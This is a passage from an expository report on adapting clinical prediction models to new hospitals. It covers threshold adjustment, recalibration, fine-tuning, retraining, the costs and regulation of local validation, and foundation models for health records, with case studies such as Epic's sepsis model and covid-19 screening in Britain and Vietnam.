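Adjusting the cut-off requires only the model's scores, so it works even for a commercial product whose maker keeps the weights secret. However, it does not change how the model ranks patients, so the AUROC stays the same. If the ranking is poor, lowering the cut-off catches more sick patients but also flags many more healthy ones.

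One hospital may need several cut-offs, just as the Swiss mammography program needed different ones for different makes of machine. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham. The cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Even at 18, the model flagged 36% of those patients, and only about one flag in five was correct.

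### Recalibrating the probabilities

Recalibration replaces each predicted probability p with a corrected one, p':

logit(p') = a + b × logit(p)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. The number a moves all the predictions up or down together. The number b spreads them out if it is above 1 and pulls them closer together if it is between 0 and 1. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* distinguishes between changing only a, known as recalibration-in-the-large, and changing both, known as logistic calibration. A hospital can estimate both numbers with a simple regression on local outcomes.

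Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients at the training hospital and 2% at the new one, but looks the same in those who have it. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a patient with inputs x has the disease:

odds = [p(x | disease) / p(x | no disease)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)]

The first bracket is the same at both hospitals, so only the second needs correcting. Therefore b = 1 and

a = logit(0.02) − logit(0.10) = −3.89 + 2.20 = −1.69

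For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, logit(0.30) is −0.85. Adding the correction *a* gives −2.54, which converts back to a probability of about 7%. The same correction changes the "47%" beside each alert in the earlier prevalence example to the true figure of 14%. In this special case, the hospital needs only the two prevalences, not individual patients' outcomes.

Recalibration does not change the ranking of patients by predicted risk as long as b is positive, so a hospital that uses the model only for alerts could get the same result by moving the cut-off. In this example, an alert at a true risk of 30% would require a cut-off of 70% on the uncorrected scale. Recalibration matters when doctors use the percentage itself, for example to decide whether a treatment is worth its risks.

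The correction also has to be fitted to patients at the new site. In the blood-pressure study, recalibration barely helped because the team had fitted it to the training hospital's patients.

Paredes Cotoré and Fernández López (2026), in *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer*, show the benefits and limits of recalibration. They tested a published regression model that predicts whether treatment before surgery will completely clear a rectal tumour. Its AUROC was 0.62 on 348 patients at their hospital in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, compared with 0.78 in the original team's external validation.

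The best-fitting b was 0.57, so if the model gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the actual odds differed less than fourfold. Recalibration brought the predicted and observed rates into agreement, but the AUROC stayed at 0.62 and the corrected probabilities ranged only from about 12% to 31%. No patient's probability was high enough to justify avoiding surgery based on the model alone.

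The team then re-estimated the weights of all six inputs on local data. The AUROC was 0.60 after an adjustment for overfitting. Even without the adjustment it was only 0.63, so new weights could hardly have helped. Paredes Cotoré and Fernández López conclude that the inputs themselves contain too little information. However, they excluded patients who had avoided surgery because their tumours seemed to have disappeared, which removed some of the clearest successes and may have made the remaining patients harder to rank.

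### When the same score hides different risks

Recalibration applies the same correction to everyone with the same score. It therefore fails if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed for some of those patients and not for others. Suppose a sepsis model uses lactate and whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture. The new hospital orders cultures for almost everyone, so an order there means much less. Two equally large groups of patients have the same predicted risk:

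| Patients | Original prediction | True risk at the new hospital | Recalibrated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate, no culture ordered | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| Normal lactate, culture ordered | 30% | 6% | 18% |

The recalibrated predictions would pass an ordinary calibration check, because 18% of the patients given an 18% risk do have sepsis, but the prediction for each of these patients is wrong by 12 percentage points. Recalibration also leaves a patient with moderately raised lactate, whose risk is 20% at both hospitals, ranked below the patients in the second row, whose true risk is 6%. These errors can only be corrected by reducing the weight on culture orders, which adjusting a and b cannot do.

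Similarly, the guidance paper *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that simple updates are difficult when the effects of the inputs differ between settings, and that researchers may then have to re-estimate those effects individually.

Average performance may not reveal that a model needs adapting. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* used a series of statistical tests to choose between small and large updates. The tests favoured refitting the whole model, even though the different versions had similar discrimination and calibration.

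### Fine-tuning a neural network

Fine-tuning changes the weights inside the network. It repeats the usual training step on local patients:

new W = W − η × gradient of L

where L is the error on local patients, the gradient shows how that error changes with each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Ordinary training starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from the other hospital's. With a small η and few steps, the network stays close to where it started. With larger steps it adapts further, but it may lose what it learned from the original patients, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This could harm local patients too, if they have a condition that was common in the original data but is rare in the local data.

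Developers can update every layer or freeze some of them. Freezing leaves fewer weights to fit, so the model is less likely to overfit a small dataset. But if the frozen layers contain filters suited to another scanner's images, those filters will remain poorly matched to the local images.

In the blood-culture example, fine-tuning could teach the network that an order means little at the new hospital. But the network would still depend on local ordering habits and could fail again if the hospital changed them.

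### Covid-19 screening in Britain and Vietnam

In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) compared three ways of using another hospital's model. Their small neural network detects covid-19 in emergency patients from 25 vital signs and blood results. They trained one copy at each of four NHS trusts, which each run one or more hospitals in England, and tested it at the other three. The training sets ranged from 705 patients in Bedfordshire to more than 92,000 in Oxford.

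The team used each copy unchanged, with a new cut-off, or after fine-tuning all its weights on half of the new trust's training data. The figures for transferred models are averages over the three copies from elsewhere:

| Tested at | Covid-19 cases in local training data | Covid-19 cases in test | AUROC, unchanged or new cut-off | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
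| Oxford | 556 | 2,012 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 1,182 | 384 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 255 | 91 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 85 | 29 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

Fine-tuning improved the AUROC at every site, but only by 0.007 to 0.020. The fine-tuned models came close to the local ones with half as much local data. In Bedfordshire, the fine-tuned model scored higher than the local one after training on only about 350 patients, although a test with 29 cases is too small to establish such a small difference.

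The effect on sensitivity was larger. The team had aimed for 85%:

| Tested at | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new cut-off | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Portsmouth | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Birmingham | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| Bedfordshire | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Moving the cut-off therefore achieved nearly all of the gain in sensitivity without changing the network. It also produced more false positives, because the ranking had not improved. This could still be a good first step for a hospital mainly concerned about missed cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could begin with an unchanged model, which needs no local cases, and adapt it as cases accumulate. This approach would have been useful early in the pandemic.

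Even the "unchanged" models had some local adjustment, because the team standardised each trust's inputs with that trust's own mean and standard deviation. If an analyser reads 20% too high, standardising removes the error, because the value, the mean and the standard deviation all rise by the same proportion. It would also hide a real difference, such as sicker patients at the new hospital. A fixed model without this step might have done worse.

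The four trusts belong to one health service and tested similar patients. A follow-up study, *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), tested the Oxford model at two infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam, a much greater change of setting. In Ho Chi Minh City 75% of the patients had covid-19, and in Hanoi 65% did, compared with 4% to 12% at the British trusts. The model used only the inputs that both countries recorded.

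| Model | AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUROC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Oxford model, fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Oxford model, fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Trained only in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Trained only in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |

With its British cut-off, the unchanged model flagged 83% of the Hanoi patients who had covid-19 and 84% of those who did not. Neither another cut-off nor a correction for prevalence could have made it useful. The patients without covid-19 also differed, since in Britain they included everyone admitted as an emergency, whereas in Vietnam most had other serious infections. This made them harder to classify because, as the team points out, covid-19 is more difficult to tell from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg.

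Fine-tuning clearly helped, and the model adapted in Ho Chi Minh City also outperformed the original in Hanoi. But fine-tuning did not always beat training on local patients alone. In Hanoi, the locally trained model scored 0.662 and the one fine-tuned there scored 0.650, a difference that chance could explain. All the scores remained modest, which suggests that these routine measurements contain limited information for such a difficult distinction.

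### How many local patients fine-tuning needs

The British study used different amounts of data for fine-tuning and local training. Liang, Nguyen and Jiang compared the two methods with equal numbers of local patients in *Generalizability issues with deep learning models in medicine and their potential solutions* (2020). Their network converts cone-beam CT, a low-quality scan that radiotherapy staff use to position patients, into an image that resembles ordinary CT.

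They trained the original network on 94 patients with head and neck cancer, all scanned on machines made by Varian. They then tried it on five other groups of patients. For each group, they also trained a network on 15 of its patients, trained another on those 15 together with the original 94, and fine-tuned the original network on the same 15. The table gives the average error in Hounsfield units, the CT brightness scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0:

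| New patients and scanner | Unprocessed scan | Original network | 15 new patients only | Old and new patients together | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, Varian | 43.8 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Prostate, Elekta Versa | 81.8 | 46.8 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 22.4 |
| Prostate, Elekta Agility | 119.9 | 60.5 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 27.0 |
| Cervix, Elekta Agility | 99.9 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 22.1 |
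| Pancreas, Elekta Versa | 55.4 | 37.2 | 25.2 | 26.3 | 23.6 |

Changing the manufacturer affected the original network's performance much more than changing the part of the body scanned on a Varian machine. The network still removed between a third and a half of the error on Elekta scans, but the locally trained networks did better, and fine-tuning had the lowest error in all four Elekta groups. Comparing only the images before and after conversion could therefore have made the original network seem to transfer well.

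Liang and colleagues then varied the number of local patients from 5 to 39 in one of the Elekta prostate groups and repeated each training run ten times. With 39 patients, who supplied 2,730 images, the three methods performed similarly. With fewer patients, the fine-tuned network lost the least accuracy and the network trained on old and new patients together lost the most. The team attributes the combined network's larger loss to imbalance, since five new patients have little influence in a training set with 94 old ones.

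All the scans came from one institution, and each test group had only 10 or 11 patients. The patient numbers also do not apply to models trained on patient records. Fifteen patients supplied more than 1,000 images, and this type of network needs no expert labels, whereas a sepsis model gets only one outcome from each hospital stay, and most stays do not involve sepsis.

Even fewer local patients were enough for an easier task, recognising which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023) took a network trained for this task on 1,792 patients in Spain and fine-tuned only its last four layers for centres in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. Performance stopped improving after about four to six local patients.

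| Centre | Best AUROC, trained on local patients only | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 0.903 | 0.998 |
| Egypt | 0.908 | 0.988 |
| Malawi | 0.933 | 0.992 |
| Ghana | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Uganda | 0.995 | 1.000 |

Most of the advantage in Algeria came from the Spanish training, because the Spanish network already scored about 0.979 there before any fine-tuning. Each centre had only 25 patients, half of them used for testing, so the near-perfect scores are uncertain. The African datasets had no images in the "other" category, so the team used Spanish ones. During fine-tuning, the network could have learned to associate the look of a Spanish image with "other", which would have made the task easier.

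Training on Spanish and local images together was less reliable, as in the CT study. The result depended heavily on how many Spanish images the team included, and each pass through the data took eight times as long as in fine-tuning.

### Retraining and Epic's second sepsis model

A hospital that retrains a model from scratch keeps only the design and discards the old weights. It can also remove inputs it never records, whereas a fine-tuned network still needs all the original inputs. Retraining from scratch suits hospitals with large datasets, which gain little from starting with existing weights.

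Decision-tree models are usually retrained from scratch, because tree methods need the whole training dataset at once and developers cannot normally fine-tune them. For this reason, Yang and colleagues used a neural network instead of XGBoost, even though XGBoost had worked well in earlier covid-19 research.

Epic specified the design, inputs and training settings for version 2 of its sepsis model, an ensemble of decision trees. The Mass General Brigham hospital system matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023. Few hospitals have that much data, but those that do can train the model locally without having to design one.

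Wong and colleagues provide the largest test of locally tuned copies, with 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | PPV at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
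| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The four copies did not perform equally well even after local tuning. Wong and colleagues think sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it later on a ward. The two lowest AUROCs came from large referral centres, where more cases begin late and the patients are more complicated. Tuning cannot remove these differences in the difficulty of the task.

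Tuning also cannot replace a missing test. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. Their share of sepsis cases ranged from 10% at Emory to 30% at Michigan. A hospital with many such patients would need faster blood tests to get useful warnings for them.

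The wide range of cut-offs could occur even if each locally tuned model were perfectly calibrated, because the score that catches 60% of cases depends on how ill the septic patients look before onset. The scores are also not true probabilities, as Dutta and colleagues found that calibration remained relatively poor after local training. If the score stands for a percentage, it differed from the observed risk by about 5 percentage points on average, in a population where only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. Recalibration could probably correct much of this error.

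Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 on the same patients, and version 2 outperformed it at every health system and every cut-off. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The improvement cannot be credited to local tuning alone, because Epic had also replaced a regression equation with decision trees and addressed problems with version 1's inputs and outcome labels.

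The comparison may also slightly favour version 2, because staff saw its alerts but not the scores from version 1. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, which made the alert more likely to count as correct. However, sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

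Wong and colleagues could not measure the benefit of tuning because all four health systems had tuned the model before the study began. The nearest comparison is the untuned copy that Tuttle and colleagues tested in the Boston area. For whole hospital stays, its AUROC of 0.86 and its PPV of 14.5% (at a similar sensitivity) were both within the range of the tuned copies. Tuning may therefore add less than the gap between the two versions suggests.

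The hour-by-hour results suggest the opposite, but the two copies were scored differently. The untuned copy had an average AUROC of 0.62, whereas the copy trained at Mass General Brigham scored 0.84 for predictions up to eight hours ahead. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the 0.62 by averaging separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, so they compared patients only with others at the same stage of their stay. In an analysis that pools all the predictions, a model can also score higher by predicting more risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common. A fair test would run a tuned and an untuned copy silently on the same patients and score them in the same way.

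## What retraining and revalidation cost

Whether a hospital should tune a model depends on both the cost and the gain in accuracy, but there is much less evidence on cost. The most useful figures come from one application at Duke, one audit at Stanford and one modelled case in Calgary, and each covers a different part of the work.

### The steps in one local version

| Step | What staff do | When they have to repeat it |
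|---|---|---|
| Extracting and mapping data | Find each input in the local records and match its code and unit | After a change of record software, laboratory or scanner |
| Labelling | Establish which past patients had the condition | For every retraining and every new test, since both need recent cases |
| Training | Fit the weights and check the result | At every retraining |
| Silent testing | Run the model on current patients without showing anyone the scores | Before first use and after any large update |
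| Approval | Review safety, privacy and legal status | Before first use and after some updates |
| Staff training | Teach doctors and nurses what an alert means and how to respond | When the staff or the alerts change |
| Monitoring | Compare predictions with outcomes | For as long as the model is in use |

Mapping is the work that least needs repeating, because a second model can reuse many of the same inputs. *Evaluation and Monitoring* describes two stages of testing, first on the hospital's own past records and then silent testing. It warns that a vendor's test data can't replace the first stage, even if they come from similar hospitals. For imaging models, *Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging* recommends a separate system outside the clinical one, which the hospital has to build before it can test anything. Privacy rules, developers' intellectual property and the models'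 differing technical requirements make that harder.

Hospitals can easily forget to budget for monitoring a model after it is deployed. At the University of Pennsylvania, an algorithm prompts cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients who are likely to die soon. During the covid-19 pandemic it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. A routine check revealed the decline, but by then the tool had failed to prompt hundreds of these conversations. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, says many institutions do not routinely check for such problems.

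### What the published figures show

The best-known estimate comes from *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017). Duke has an application that identifies patients with chronic kidney disease who should see a specialist, and validating it and integrating it into clinical work cost $217,138. The book chapter *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"* (Sendak, Gulamali and Balu, 2024) explains why the next hospital saves so little. Hospitals customise their record systems so heavily that someone must harmonise the data again, and each hospital must also reorganise staff work around the predictions.

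*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports the time needed just to check existing models at Stanford. The team audited two models that predict death within a year, one from Epic and one built at Stanford. The work took 145 person-hours in primary care, 88 in inpatient oncology and 111 in general hospital medicine, an average of 115 per setting. The total was 344 person-hours, although Scientific American gives 115 hours for auditing both models.

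In primary care, the team spent 51 hours asking doctors for labels and organising gifts of chocolate to encourage replies. The doctors needed only about six hours to answer. Data processing and analysis took 41 hours, and working out the sample size took 25. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take 75 hours on average, because they could reuse their code and presentations. Better coding tools since 2022 may have reduced this further, but a team would still have to negotiate data access and wait for replies. Each audit took 8 to 10 months from start to finish, even though Stanford already had much of the data in OMOP format.

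The most detailed breakdown is a model of costs and not a record of spending. Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, estimated what it would cost in Calgary to develop and run a deep-learning system that finds blocked arteries in the brain on CT scans of stroke patients:

| Component | Expected cost in Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Staff time to prepare data, label scans, train and test | 29,827 once |
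| Cloud hosting | 96,610 a year |
| One machine-learning engineer for upkeep, retraining and monitoring | 91,728 a year |

Each training scan requires about 34 minutes of staff time, including 22 for labelling and seven for setting up and supervising the training. Both of these component figures are assumptions, and the labelling time comes from another study. The estimate excludes the cost of graphics processors for training because the original developers owned theirs.

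Computing is a significant expense, since hosting makes up about half of the running cost. Staff still cost more over the first year (C$121,555 compared with C$96,610), and the estimate has no separate items for approval, silent testing or teaching doctors to use the system, most of which would add staff time. TechTarget's *The cost of AI in healthcare explained* also names specialist pay as the likely largest cost, and puts average US compensation for an AI director at about $200,000. The evidence suggests that staff are the main expense, but none of these sources compares full staff costs with full computing costs.

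Commercial developers can spread their costs over many customers. *Beyond Ethics* (2025) uses interviews with start-up managers to estimate that an FDA-approved product for a task such as screening eye photographs costs $3.44 million to develop. If each hospital that bought it then spent as much as Duke on local work, the first sixteen hospitals would together spend more than the product cost to develop. The two figures come from different kinds of product, so the comparison is only rough.

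### How the cost multiplies

Sendak and colleagues estimated in 2017 that repeating the kidney project at every multihospital system in the United States would cost $38.8 million, about 179 times the Duke figure. The 2024 chapter gives nearly $40 million for "all US hospitals", but that must be a mistake, because the country has about 6,000 hospitals and the total would be less than $7,000 for each.

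That estimate covers one model, installed once. If H is the number of hospitals, M the number of models at each, c the cost of the first installation, U the number of later updates and r the cost of an update as a share of c, then

total = H × M × c × (1 + r × U)

If ten hospitals each install five models, and c is Duke's $217,138, installation costs $10.9 million. If each model then needs four updates, each costing a fifth as much as the installation, the total rises to $19.5 million. The one-fifth is an invented figure, since none of these studies reports what an update costs. The formula overstates the total if the models share inputs, because each hospital then pays for much of the mapping only once.

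Testing time also adds up, even if a hospital never retrains its models. At 75 hours per model, a hospital that repeated a Stanford-style audit of 20 models every year in a single department would need 1,500 hours a year, most of a full-time job. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care and a member of the audit team, asked Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

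### Hospitals with few cases and no data scientists

Small hospitals pay much the same fixed costs but spread them over fewer patients. In the Calgary model, the stroke system saves C$54.65 per patient, mainly by shortening the time specialists spend reading scans. It must therefore process 3,992 patients to recover its first-year cost, and about 3,450 a year after that. Idoko and colleagues assume 5,000 patients a year, roughly the number of strokes in all of Alberta.

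If ten hospitals divided those patients equally and shared one system, together they would save about C$273,000 a year and pay C$188,000 to run it. If each ran its own version, each would save about C$27,000 and pay C$188,000, so the ten together would lose C$1.6 million a year. Even the shared system is a doubtful investment, because in the pessimistic scenario it hasn't paid for itself after five years, and shorter reading times save money only if the hospital can use the freed hours for something else. A model that transfers badly would also take longer to check, which would reduce the saving.

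Testing the model also takes longer when there are few cases. At the Boston rate of sepsis, a hospital with 2,500 stays a year would need three years to collect the roughly 7,500 stays needed to estimate sensitivity precisely, and its patients or practices could change in that time.

Sendak and colleagues report in the 2024 chapter that AI use is concentrated in academic medical centres, which account for only 35% of US hospital admissions. In their experience, the size of a health system matters less than whether it has its own AI experts. Large systems without them tend to rely on the supplier of their record software. Payment rules also discourage adoption, since a hospital paid for each service may lose income when a model prevents complications.

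Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to Scientific American. The Stanford audit suggests that his claim was too strong, although it tested predictions against doctors' judgements and did not measure whether patients benefited.

A small hospital can still adjust an alert threshold, share a testing team with neighbouring hospitals or send its scans to a regional centre. It might also build a simpler model. In intensive care, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that simple models trained only on local data often outperformed complex ones trained elsewhere. Building one requires enough local cases and someone to maintain the model.

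### Which changes need a regulator's approval

In the United States, the maker of an FDA-cleared device normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining can easily have such an effect. A maker that retrained its model separately for 200 hospitals could, in the worst case, need 200 submissions.

In December 2022, Congress created a way around this called the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission. Under the FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, a plan should describe each change, include a protocol for retraining and testing with the results a new version must achieve, and assess the benefits and risks. A plan can allow different versions at different hospitals.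 It could cover retraining on images from a new scanner, for example, but not turning a program that detects lung nodules into one that detects fractures, because the device must keep its intended use.

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers of most diagnostic software to get a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. They also need the notified body's approval before making changes that could affect safety or performance. The regulation has had no general equivalent of the American plans, although the European Commission proposed one in December 2025.

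The EU's AI Act does contain a similar idea. A high-risk system must be reassessed after a substantial modification, but if it continues to learn after sale, changes that its maker specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028.

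| Change | United States | European Union | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital picks a cut-off that the maker's instructions allow | No new submission | No new assessment | Maker for the device, hospital for its choice |
| Maker retrains within an authorised plan | No new submission | Notified body may still have to approve | Maker |
| Maker retrains without a plan | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Approval if the change could affect safety or performance | Maker |
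| Hospital retrains a purchased product by itself | Hospital may take on the maker's duties | Hospital may take on the maker's duties | Hospital, for the changed version |

European hospitals can also build devices for their own use under lighter rules, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. They may not transfer such a device to another legal entity, so a university hospital could not use this exemption to supply its model to a small independent hospital, which would otherwise be an obvious way to share the cost.

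Hospitals still face costs of their own after a tool is authorised. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) notes that regulators check whether a tool works, but not whether it is worth its price or suits a hospital's routines, so users must pay for whatever else it requires. It also cites a finding that almost half of the tools authorised in the United States had no clinical validation. Many risk scores built into record software have reached US hospitals without FDA authorisation, and the hospital may be the only one checking updates to them.

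### Should a model have to work everywhere?

These costs would matter less if developers could build one model that worked at every hospital, but Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that for many tasks this is the wrong goal. In their hypothetical example, a model that predicts a contagious bowel infection helps hospital A prevent outbreaks but fails at hospital B, which does not have hospital A's policy of restricting antibiotics. They do not think this is a reason for hospital A to stop using the model.

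They would instead ask how, when and why a model works, so that hospital A knows to update it if the antibiotic policy changes. A model must still work on future patients at its own hospital. They accept that research into disease itself, such as a search for biological markers, should aim for broad generality, since the choice of measuring equipment should not affect the answer.

Futoma and colleagues say that developers face an inherent trade-off between local performance and generality. The experiment with four intensive-care datasets only weakly supports this, since adding outside data to the local data never lowered the AUROC by more than 0.012. The trade-off is clearer when the training set contains no data from the hospital where the model will be used.

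In *All models are local* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that recurring local validation should replace the single external test as the standard for models. Each hospital would first test the model on its own past records, then run it silently, fine-tune it on the data collected during that period and repeat the checks for as long as it uses the model. The published version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that only a local test can show how staff at different hospitals respond to the same recommendation.

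Their case is strongest for inputs that reflect how a hospital operates. They say that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Shah, a member of the same team, contrasts such models with those based purely on biology, which should work for everyone. He suggests that hospitals share "recipes" for training and testing models instead of finished models. He also points out that vendors earn more if they can train a model once and sell it ten times.

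Biological inputs are hard to separate from operational ones in practice. The Swiss program gave much lower scores to mammograms from one manufacturer's machines, even though a mammogram seems purely biological. A hospital would therefore be unwise to skip the local test, even for a model whose inputs look biological.

### The case for keeping an outside test

The most obvious objection to recurring local validation is that every hospital has to pay for it repeatedly. One external test costs far less in total, and it can rule out a poor model before hundreds of hospitals spend months on it. Youssef and colleagues say in the preprint that external validation may not be necessary. That seems too strong, because a hospital choosing among ten products cannot run all ten silently and needs outside results to make a shortlist.

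Inequality between hospitals is a harder problem. If safe use requires local data and experts, the hospitals that have them will benefit first. Youssef and colleagues reply that a hospital without past records can still collect data in a silent pilot phase. They reject relying on a test at a similar hospital, because no validated measure of similarity exists and two hospitals with similar patients may work very differently. However, a hospital that lacks staff would still have that problem with a silent pilot.

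Relying on general models does not protect poorer hospitals either. Mitchell, Dee and Celi warn in *Generalisability through local validation* that repeatedly leaving data-poor regions out of the data could perpetuate global health inequity. A general model built mostly from rich hospitals' records may fail at hospitals that are not equipped to notice. Sendak and colleagues, in the 2024 chapter, want accreditation bodies to require local validation and public money to fund shared infrastructure and training. Without that money, the requirement could stop small hospitals from using AI.

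Local tuning also makes results harder to compare. If 200 hospitals run 200 versions, a failure at one is weak evidence about the others, and a rare harm may never occur often enough in any one version to be noticed. Hospitals could recover much of this information if they used the same outcome definitions and published all their results, including bad ones, and if the vendor recorded which version each hospital was running. Their local tests would together be a very large external validation of the training method.

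Local data can also teach a model local mistakes. Suppose 100 patients at a hospital have sepsis, but staff recognise only 60 of them, so the other 40 appear in the records as patients without it. The hospital compares a model tuned on those records with one from elsewhere:

| | Locally tuned model | Outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised cases caught | 54 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Unrecognised cases caught | 4 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
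| Sensitivity in the local test | 90% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 58% | 80% |

The worse model scores higher on the local test. The test counts the outside model's 32 most valuable alerts as false alarms, and repeating it every year would give the same wrong result.

In the Stanford audit, waiting a year to see who died would have taken too long, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if each patient died within a set period. In inpatient oncology, doctors considered 22 patients recorded as Hispanic or Latino and of "Other" race likely to die within a year. Epic's model flagged only 2 of them, a sensitivity of 9%, compared with 27% overall. Lu and colleagues could not tell from the doctors' answers alone whether the model had underestimated these patients' risk or the doctors had overestimated it. Recorded deaths would settle the question. For sepsis, the label depends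 on what staff noticed and which tests they ordered, so a hospital would need independent experts to review a sample of records, including those of patients whom nobody suspected of having it.

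## General-purpose models that accept varying inputs

A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In principle, it could accept whatever data a hospital records, without requiring a fixed set of inputs. Because most of the training would already be done, the hospital could use it with little local data and without repeated retraining.

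To show this, a team would have to run the model unchanged at a hospital that supplied none of its training data and compare it with a model trained there. Few studies do both. *MedJev* (2026), which tests medical predictions made without task-specific training, recommends similarly comparing the unmodified model, the same model after recalibration on limited local data, and a conventional model trained for the task.

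### How each type of model takes in a patient

A pretrained record model takes a patient's history as a list of events and learns by predicting what comes next, so pretraining needs no labels. The network turns the list X into a vector R, and a small classifier called a head turns R into a risk:

R = f(X; W)

risk = sigmoid(w · R + b)

*A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compares networks in which R has 768 numbers. The head therefore has only 769 weights, while the largest network has about 120 million. A hospital can freeze W and fit the head on relatively few patients, but it still needs labelled local data, so a "frozen" model with a local head has still been adapted to the new site.

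Image foundation models work in much the same way. They learn from unlabelled images, for example by reconstructing hidden patches, and then produce a vector R for each image.

A language model takes the patient record as text. In *EHR2Path* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2025), a heart rate of 82 five hours ago and 80 one hour ago becomes "Heart Rate: 5:82, 1:80", and a measurement that nobody took is left out. This avoids the false signal created by filling the gap with a median, though the information is still missing. Pellegrini and colleagues tested the method only on MIMIC-IV, a dataset from a Boston hospital, so they did not show that it transfers to other hospitals.

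An agent is a language model with tools. It can search a record system, write and run code, or operate other software, so it can look for inputs it needs that a user hasn't supplied.

### Record models with no local training

Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, built a model of clinical records that needs no task-specific head. They trained it on the records of about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York to predict all the diagnoses, drugs and test results at a patient's next visit. To estimate the two-year risk of heart failure, they add a marker for a visit two years ahead and combine the model's scores for all the heart failure codes.

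Chronic diagnoses recur across visits, so a model can score well just by repeating earlier ones. The team therefore gave repeated events less weight in training and tested the model only on first diagnoses at least a year away.

At NYU, the model's average AUROC over seven diseases was 0.780 at two years and 0.752 at five. A second network, pretrained on the same data and fine-tuned separately for each disease, scored 0.767 and 0.757. Fine-tuning for each disease therefore added almost nothing at the home hospital.

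The team then ran the model unchanged on records from Stanford, where some codes had no exact equivalent and some inputs were absent. This experiment meets both conditions. The best model trained on Stanford's own labels scored higher than the outside model for every disease. The outside model could still be useful to a hospital that has no labelled cases for training its own.

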